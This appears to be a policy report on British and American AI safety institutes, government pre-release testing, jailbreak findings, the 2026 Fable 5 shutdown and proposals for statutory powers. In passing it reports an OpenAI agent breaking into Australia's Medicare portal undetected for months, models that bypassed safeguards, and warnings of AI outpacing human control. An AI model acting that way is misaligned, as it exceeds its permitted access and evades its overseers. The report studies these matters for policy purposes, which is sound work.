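Almost any improvement fits this theory. For example, AISI reported that the effort needed to jailbreak models rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The institute's testing may have contributed, but so may the companies' own research, the private firms they hire, or customers who want a safer product. Comparing the two models can't separate these causes.

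A better test would compare models the institute had examined with models from the same company that it hadn't. Anthropic's releases of September 2026 might allow this, since the British institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before launch and, if ITPro is right, did not test Opus 5.5 either. Nobody has published such a comparison. Even that comparison could miss some of the effect of testing, because Anthropic built both models when it could have expected British tests, and the models might already have benefited from preparing for them.

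Critics worry that a voluntary test makes a product look approved even though the tester has no power to object. The companies openly acknowledge the reputational benefit. OpenAI lists "accountability and trust" among the gains from outside testing, and also mentions wider adoption of AI. UK AISI has said since 2023 that it doesn't certify models as safe, but a customer who reads that a government institute tested a product may not know that.

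In the opening summary of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that external testers looked for gaps and that it repairs the jailbreaks they report. It waits until the ninth of the card's ten chapters to add that UK AISI got past the safeguards in every round. OpenAI directs readers to METR's full report on the model, but presents UK AISI's findings only in its own summary.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes that the institute's findings don't bind anyone and that institutes in different countries use different methods. For these reasons, some people argue that their tests can't be grounds for calling a model safe or unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about the differences between the British and American tests.

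The article also describes an exercise in which the institute tested 22 models, found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. The models were anonymous, so a bank choosing a supplier could not learn which one had the fewest weaknesses, and the exercise gave no company a commercial reason to do better than its rivals.

The argument that companies use government testing as a seal of approval is weaker when the tester can publish bad news under its own name. UK AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's system card included the institute's expectation of more jailbreaks, which a company interested only in a seal of approval would have left out. The argument is stronger in the United States, where a company can still tell customers that the government's institute tested its model. The institute has not published its results since the White House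 halted publication in June 2026, so customers can't use them to judge the test's value.

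## Who decided on model releases in Washington in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government took two Anthropic models off the market, then persuaded OpenAI to release its next model to a short list of customers first. No American administration had done either before. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order against Anthropic, and two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, so neither decision was made by CAISI, the American institute.

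The table lists the main steps of the year. "Unknown" marks points that nobody has explained publicly.

| Step in 2026 | Legal basis | Effect on releases | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | The president's authority over federal agencies; binds no company | Invites developers to share models early | Not named; its parent agency only consulted |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export control law, in a disputed reading | Both models offline for nearly three weeks | Ran tests and joined talks; did not decide |
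| Request on GPT-5.6, June | None | Limited launch, 13 days before general release | Marginal; whether it ran tests is unknown |
| Gold Eagle, July | The June order, for software vulnerabilities; none known for approving customers | Reported control over early access | Bypassed |
| Testing framework, August | The June order; voluntary | Unknown | Unknown |
| White House Accord, 29 September | None; voluntary | None known | No announced role |
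| Super Intelligence Force, October | A presidential decision | None known | Unknown |

### Mythos and the debate in May

In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. The announcement alarmed an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, citing the New York Times, reported that by early May the White House was weighing an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting every new model before it went on sale. A working group of officials and technology executives would design the process. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, which is close to what Trump signed a month later.

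The Office of the National Cyber Director was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of the models that federal, state and local governments use. Two people described the plan to Axios for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, and one said the work had begun before Mythos appeared. The alarm therefore sped up a debate that had already started.

Neither of the plans that Axios described put CAISI in charge, though it looked like a natural candidate. It signed its three new agreements with developers in the same week as these reports, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. As Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), the agreements also let it test in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

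Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

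*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the draft order with the signed one. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed order gives it up to 30. The other notable change was to add the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. The department would have had even less say under the draft.

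### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It asks developers to cooperate with the government. A company can ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government also helps choose those partners.

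The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model. Much of the press coverage described the period as the 30 days before public release, which could come much later.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves the powers departments already hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

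The order doesn't mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work, and they consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI tests for both. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, described the order as a win for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments within about a week.

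The order deliberately left some gaps for officials to fill within 60 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and relied on existing budgets. The order also left open which organisations should do the technical work, and companies could decline to take part.

Other gaps remained after the deadline. In October, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It also found no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu wanted federally funded research centres to check the assessments and NIST to publish the criteria.

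### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners who defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from both models. The company couldn't check users' nationality as they connected, so it switched the models off for everyone.

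Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the technique involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

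Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but most of those models were on general sale, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The result is a serious objection to treating Fable 5 as uniquely dangerous.

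### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's department used an "is informed" letter. With these letters, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something, and the requirement takes effect immediately. BIS had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

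In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason from the one officials were discussing with Anthropic. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The rule he cited covers such users from a fixed list of countries, but his order covered foreign nationals from every country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

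The essay's larger doubt is whether letting a foreigner use Fable 5 counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably count. But a user only sends questions and receives answers, and never sees the weights or the code. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

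The department could reply that access might amount to a slow release of the technology, because a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay called this argument weak, because the rules already exempt compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with effort. Rozenshtein suggested arguing instead that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. That argument would support blocking those answers, but to ban all foreign use, the department would have to claim that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

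The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. On 18 June, some members wrote to Lutnick about this "significant new application" of his powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A company called Legion Legaltech sued five days later.

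Anthropic disputed the facts but obeyed the order within hours, and its models were offline long before a court could consider the letter. An order that takes effect at once, even one of doubtful legality, constrains a company deciding whether to launch much more than any test result CAISI could send it.

### What CAISI did about Fable 5

CAISI tested the model, apparently days before the shutdown, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, according to Transformer. CAISI and the cyber director's office also joined talks with Anthropic the following Monday. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reported that Lutnick dialled in from the G7 summit in France.

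Other officials made the decision. Politico lists Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the head of BIS and three White House aides among those who weighed in, but not Fall, and Transformer repeats that list. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

CAISI's tests might have been an argument against the shutdown. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had caused the shutdown. Only Anthropic has reported this, since the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing. It is also not known whether CAISI had reached this view by 12 June, when it could have affected the shutdown.

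Lutnick restored access in two stages. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, after his department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the risk of the model reaching someone who shouldn't have it), according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models on the basis of a BIS evaluation, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. BIS, which enforces export rules, may have drawn on CAISI's tests, but nobody has said so.

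To secure the return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. It promised "designated government partners", which could mean CAISI, the NSA or both, earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. In his June letter, Lutnick recorded a broader commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but neither side has explained what "releases" covers.

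### OpenAI agrees to wait

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. No statute backed the request, and the June order's voluntary framework didn't exist yet.

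Sam Altman told his staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later. OpenAI did so on 9 July. The government may have delayed the general release by only about as long as Altman had told his staff to expect.

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the action against Anthropic, so the threat of similar treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. But the threat must have influenced OpenAI to some extent, because it accepted the limits while its closest competitor's best models were offline by government order.

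According to the same report, Altman and Lutnick spoke two days before the limited launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, as Axios summarized it. CAISI, which is in his department and had an agreement with OpenAI, was presumably one of them. But Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in delaying the model and then approving it. OpenAI's system card describes faults that the British institute found in GPT-5.6, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have tested the model and found nothing new, or passed on its findings privately, or not tested it at all.

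### Gold Eagle

The June order also told the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. When powerful models find thousands of flaws in widely used software, the clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicated scanning, check which flaws are real and decide which to repair first. The order gave this work to agencies that handle security and finance, and left out the Commerce Department, including CAISI.

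The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. Within days CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would decide which companies could use new frontier models early, a role the order doesn't mention. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos models to defenders, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. The government would now have to explicitly approve both lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which repeated CNBC's account.

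A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, telling CNBC that "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", as quoted by Quartz.

The official was right about the law. Under the order, companies and the government choose partners together within a voluntary framework, and the section on the clearinghouse does not give Gold Eagle the power to refuse anyone. Congress had not passed a licensing law.

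The statement is harder to accept as a description of what happened. About three weeks earlier, Lutnick had publicly announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On the day he restored approved users' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its own "short list of government-approved partners", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. By then, officials had decided who could use each company's strongest new model.

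The evidence about Gold Eagle is weaker, because it comes from CNBC's anonymous sources and most other coverage repeats them. Quartz also wrongly reported that Fable 5 was still restricted in July, weeks after Anthropic had restored it. The sources were partly describing a plan, and no company has confirmed that Gold Eagle rejected one of its partners. The claim that approval had become necessary in practice is therefore well supported for two companies in June, but only plausible as a standing rule from July. It gained some further support in September, when a senior official described the hold on British testing as standing policy.

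CAISI seems to have had no part in choosing partners. It could have supplied evidence on what a model would let partners do, but the programme's published design gives it no formal role. Anthropic agreed to join the clearinghouse at the end of June, so at least one developer did have a formal role in it.

### The unpublished framework

The order's deadline for the voluntary testing framework, 1 August, passed without an announcement. Two days later a White House official said the administration had finalised voluntary tests of hacking ability, but gave no details of how it would measure or report the results. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, noted that the statement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

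On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies to go through the text of the framework. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether this was a draft or the final version. Only the companies that might take part would learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

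The administration can reasonably keep the test questions secret, but that doesn't justify hiding which models fall under the framework, which agency runs the tests or what happens when a model does alarmingly well. Those facts would show whether a voluntary process had become a condition of release.

The review applies only to closed models, according to an Axios report summarised in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Officials probably wanted to avoid slowing American open models, which compete with Chinese ones. The exemption is odd as a security measure, because Anthropic was able to switch off its closed models in June, and no developer can switch off an open model after releasing it. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that the exemption "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

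CAISI's role in the framework is unknown. Transformer reported in July that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. It had technical staff and agreements with developers, so leaving it out would have meant rebuilding both elsewhere. But the order assigned the benchmark to the NSA, and no later announcement has given CAISI any part of the testing. In July, Google gave the government early access to a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, but Forlini's report doesn't name the agency that received it.

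### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The next initiative made the companies responsible for the checking. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. News reports say the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration still hadn't said how it would monitor them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

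An outside auditor can be an effective check if it is free to publish and hard to fire, but neither condition is certain here. The Associated Press noted that AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see and can stop using them. A company also has more influence over a firm it hires than over a government laboratory. No known term of the accord lets an auditor delay a release.

CAISI, which was about to become CAISSI, had no announced role in the accord, though its staff had more experience testing unreleased models than most auditors. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing would play if the largest companies were also being encouraged to build their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. CAISSI could write the standards the auditors use, which would suit an office inside NIST, but the administration hasn't proposed this.

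In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also joined it. Trump said its aim was to keep the United States dominant in AI, and he separately ordered his council of science and technology advisers to report on risks. The force has no known legal power over releases, but it could still matter a great deal, since the GPT-5.6 request had no legal power behind it either.

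The membership continued a shift that began in June, when the NSA gained the power to decide which models count as dangerous. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argued that choices "of immense public consequence" need a public explanation.

Nobody has said publicly which White House office CAISI's staff now informally report to, so the public doesn't know whether their test results reach the people who ask companies to hold back a model.

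## Should the institutes have legal powers?

The UK AISI can't order a company to do anything, but it can warn the prime minister. Its directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026) did so on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. They did not know how far it would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

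Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. The directors stressed that they were "highly uncertain" but warned that, if nothing changed, AI might advance faster than people could learn to supervise and control it (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). They also saw "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

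The letter also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it had begun, according to Politico, as cited in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If so, a government that waits for proof will act too late. But the warning is also hard to test, because an absence of signs doesn't count against it.

### What Burnham did with the warning

Burnham was appearing before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons' specialist committees. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

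10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the technology should serve the public. The institute's next task is to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the leaders' summit will be in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, and that Burnham conceded the world couldn't wait until then to act.

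Neither institute has had such a visible effect on a model release. In September, the Liberal Democrat leader asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham replied only that AI posed risks to national security and might also offer solutions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Less than three months later, he read the institute's warning aloud.

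The letter was only part of the cause. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised" about AI.

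None of these measures binds developers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered to have the institute evaluate their models, which several already allowed. The compact has no agreed text and will need the consent of the United States, which has assigned its own institute to guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign rules. How much other countries benefit from British expertise will depend on which models companies keep sharing with Britain.

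### Proposals for a basis in law

The table shows where the main proposals stood at the start of December 2026. The American proposals call the US institute CAISI, which was its name when they were written.

| Proposal | What the institute would get | State of play |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: Labour's promised bill on the most powerful models | Perhaps a legal footing; ministers have published no terms | Not introduced |
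| Britain: AI Safety and Security Bill | An advisory role beside a new regulator | A Commons committee's recommendation |
| Britain: amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No announced power over developers | Promised; the bill has not passed |
| United States: bill to make CAISI permanent | Legal existence and up to $20 million a year | Through committee; no known floor vote |
| United States: FRONTIER Act, on the largest developers | Under an earlier draft, the job of certifying auditors | Under revision |
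| United States: outside checks on the federal assessments | Nothing directly; its parent agency would write criteria | A think tank's proposal |

### Britain's missing bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. More than a year after the election it had not introduced a bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributes this to "competing priorities". The argument for a law has grown stronger in one respect during the delay. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the 2024 promise was based on abilities models might one day have. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown security weaknesses.

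Ministers still preferred voluntary testing. In August 2026 AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He defended the arrangements by claiming that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Within weeks Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK AISI test it. The launch didn't contradict Narayan's claim of access to "almost every" model, but Mythos 5.1 was one of the models the institute most needed to test.

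In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A bill on those grounds would have a wider purpose than testing for weapons and hacking risks. It could also return harms such as discrimination to the institute's remit, after ministers removed them in 2025.

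Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his own bill that month. It would ban any AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security by displacing or bypassing the authorities, and would let the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build one. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reported that the non-profit ControlAI wrote the text. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Sobel's lacked government support.

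The most detailed plan came in November from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, according to Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The new regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. The MPs found ten gaps in current safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models.

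The UK AISI would hold none of these powers under the committee's plan. It would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and the regulator would enforce their decision. The campaign group ControlAI wants a simpler arrangement in which the institute itself becomes the regulator, and argues that the government has already promised the institute a statutory basis. The committee's plan would take longer to set up because the new regulator would have to recruit its own specialists, and the institute needed special permission to hire specialists quickly.

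Burnham's plans of 30 November don't include either version. Instead, the government is using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The bill also covers data centres and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October Narayan said amendments would address loss of control over AI, the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and the review of serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

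Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that this contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also pointed out that the duty to report might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services.

Her last point matters most for the institute. If only victims have to report, officials will hear about an escaped AI agent only after someone outside the company has spotted it, which could take a long time. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, months passed before anyone detected and disclosed it. Requiring developers to report would at least cover the cases they find in their own logs. After the attack on the work and pensions department, the government promised another amendment, but that amendment commits ministers only to reviewing whether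 the bill's rules should cover government services.

### CAISI in Congress

In the United States, the main effort came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current allocation, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. CAISI would have continued to evaluate models and write voluntary guidelines.

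The draft put its compulsory rules elsewhere. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) also reports that the draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or its own unsupervised actions.

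Under the bill described in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), CAISI would have certified the auditors who inspect AI developers, but it could not have blocked a model. Certifying auditors is a modest power, though it's more than the centre has now.

The draft would also have barred states for three years from making laws about how companies build models, and unions, consumer groups and many Democrats rejected it for that reason. The sponsors split it into 11 bills. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee unanimously approved the one on CAISI on 25 June. This version would rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year until 2032.

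Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to provide $100 million, but then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman promised to get the funding "right" later. OpenAI also called for more money for the centre, but its funding had not increased by the end of November.

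The rules on companies went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would require risk plans, incident reports and outside audits, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By September none of the bills had reached the House floor, but Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. He told a conference that it was "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

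The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. As of 2 December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and states were moving ahead without one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

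Trahan has started to rewrite the FRONTIER Act for the new majority, possibly without Obernolte. On 19 November she published an outline of a version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That version would also add audits for recursive self-improvement, the danger described in the British letter. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but neither Trahan's outline nor the CAISI bill is known to include that power.

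The bill to make CAISI permanent should survive the change of majority, since members of both parties voted for it. Congress is less likely to give CAISI the power to halt releases. Trump's June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, and he can veto a bill that requires it. The Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override him.

In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed outside checks and published criteria, neither of which requires action by Congress. The Defense Department would choose research centres to do the checking. These centres have contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers. Agencies would keep the final decision. The elections make little difference to this plan because it depends on the administration, which has so far kept its testing framework secret.

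### Would a right of access have worked?

The main argument for legal powers is that they would end the institutes' dependence on companies' goodwill. The British record strongly supports this argument. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, and it asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused. Publicity was the only penalty available, and ministers have since declined to say which models the institute receives. A law could require companies to provide, for example, a near-final version of each model and a copy without its safeguards, for a fixed number of days.

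Legal powers would have helped in 2024, when Anthropic found testing difficult and Meta didn't think it should have to comply with British rules. It's much less clear that they would have helped in 2026. Parliament can make a company meet conditions before it sells something in Britain, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so there was no British launch for a regulator to block. The regulator could threaten Anthropic's other products, but carrying out the threat would deprive British users of models that have nothing to do with the dispute.

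American orders are a further obstacle. In June Howard Lutnick barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic obeyed within hours. If an order like that conflicted with a British demand for access, a company would very probably follow the American order, because its main offices, most of its staff and many of its customers are in the United States.

A British law might still have been useful during the 17-day interruption that autumn. The White House had reportedly made a request with no statute behind it, and a company can more easily refuse a request if it has a legal duty to do the opposite. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have wanted to refuse. Britain would have more leverage if it had more to offer them, and Ough thought building many more data centres and backing open-weight models would help.

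Congress doesn't face this problem, because most of the leading developers are American and must obey its laws. CAISI lacks protection from its own government. A statute that made the centre permanent and gave it $20 million a year would make it harder to close, but White House officials could still tell it to keep its reports private, as they did in June, unless Congress also required it to publish them.

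### Would companies share less?

Opponents of legal powers argue that companies tell more to a body that can't punish them. The institutes' closest collaborations fit this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI both handed over internal details of their safeguards, though no law required it. OpenAI even published that the UK AISI had got past the safeguards on GPT-5.6, and launched the model anyway. If the UK AISI could have blocked the launch, OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to limit what its testers saw.

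Some American lawmakers accept this reasoning for accidents. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which House Republicans introduced in November, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including AI-related ones. The board could not regulate, and nobody could face civil or criminal liability on the basis of its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The bill's sponsors evidently think people are franker when an investigator can't use their answers against them.

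But when institutes rely on goodwill, only the companies that choose to cooperate have been frank with them. There is no public case of xAI giving the British institute a model before release. Not all developers oppose compulsion, though. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators. This only partly answers the objection, because it is easier for a company to endorse a principle than to accept a ban on its next product.

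The Commons committee tried to keep companies frank with the institute by separating it from the regulator. That helps less than it seems to, because the institute would still give ministers its evidence, and a company would have to assume that anything the institute's testers learned could support an order to stop. A rule against passing on such findings would restore the frankness, but then officials could know about a serious danger and be unable to act on it. The better compromise is probably to require a minimum level of access by law and leave deeper cooperation voluntary. A company that gave only the minimum would still give more access than Anthropic gave with Mythos 5.1.

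### Who would watch the regulator?

A regulator can also come to serve the companies it regulates. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in 2024 that this risk was "real and growing" as companies raced to dominate the market, according to Society for Computers and Law. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to, and the UK AISI has recruited several of its leaders from them. People also move from government to industry. In a September 2026 letter published by UK Parliament, a committee raised concerns that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs a government research agency, had taken a global lobbying role.

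This danger exists even without legal powers, because an institute that needs a company's permission to see its models has a reason not to offend it. A legal right of access would remove that reason, but companies would lobby a regulator much harder if it could block a product worth billions. So far the British institute has published results that embarrass the companies it relies on. The clearest interference has come from politicians, who stopped CAISI's reports.

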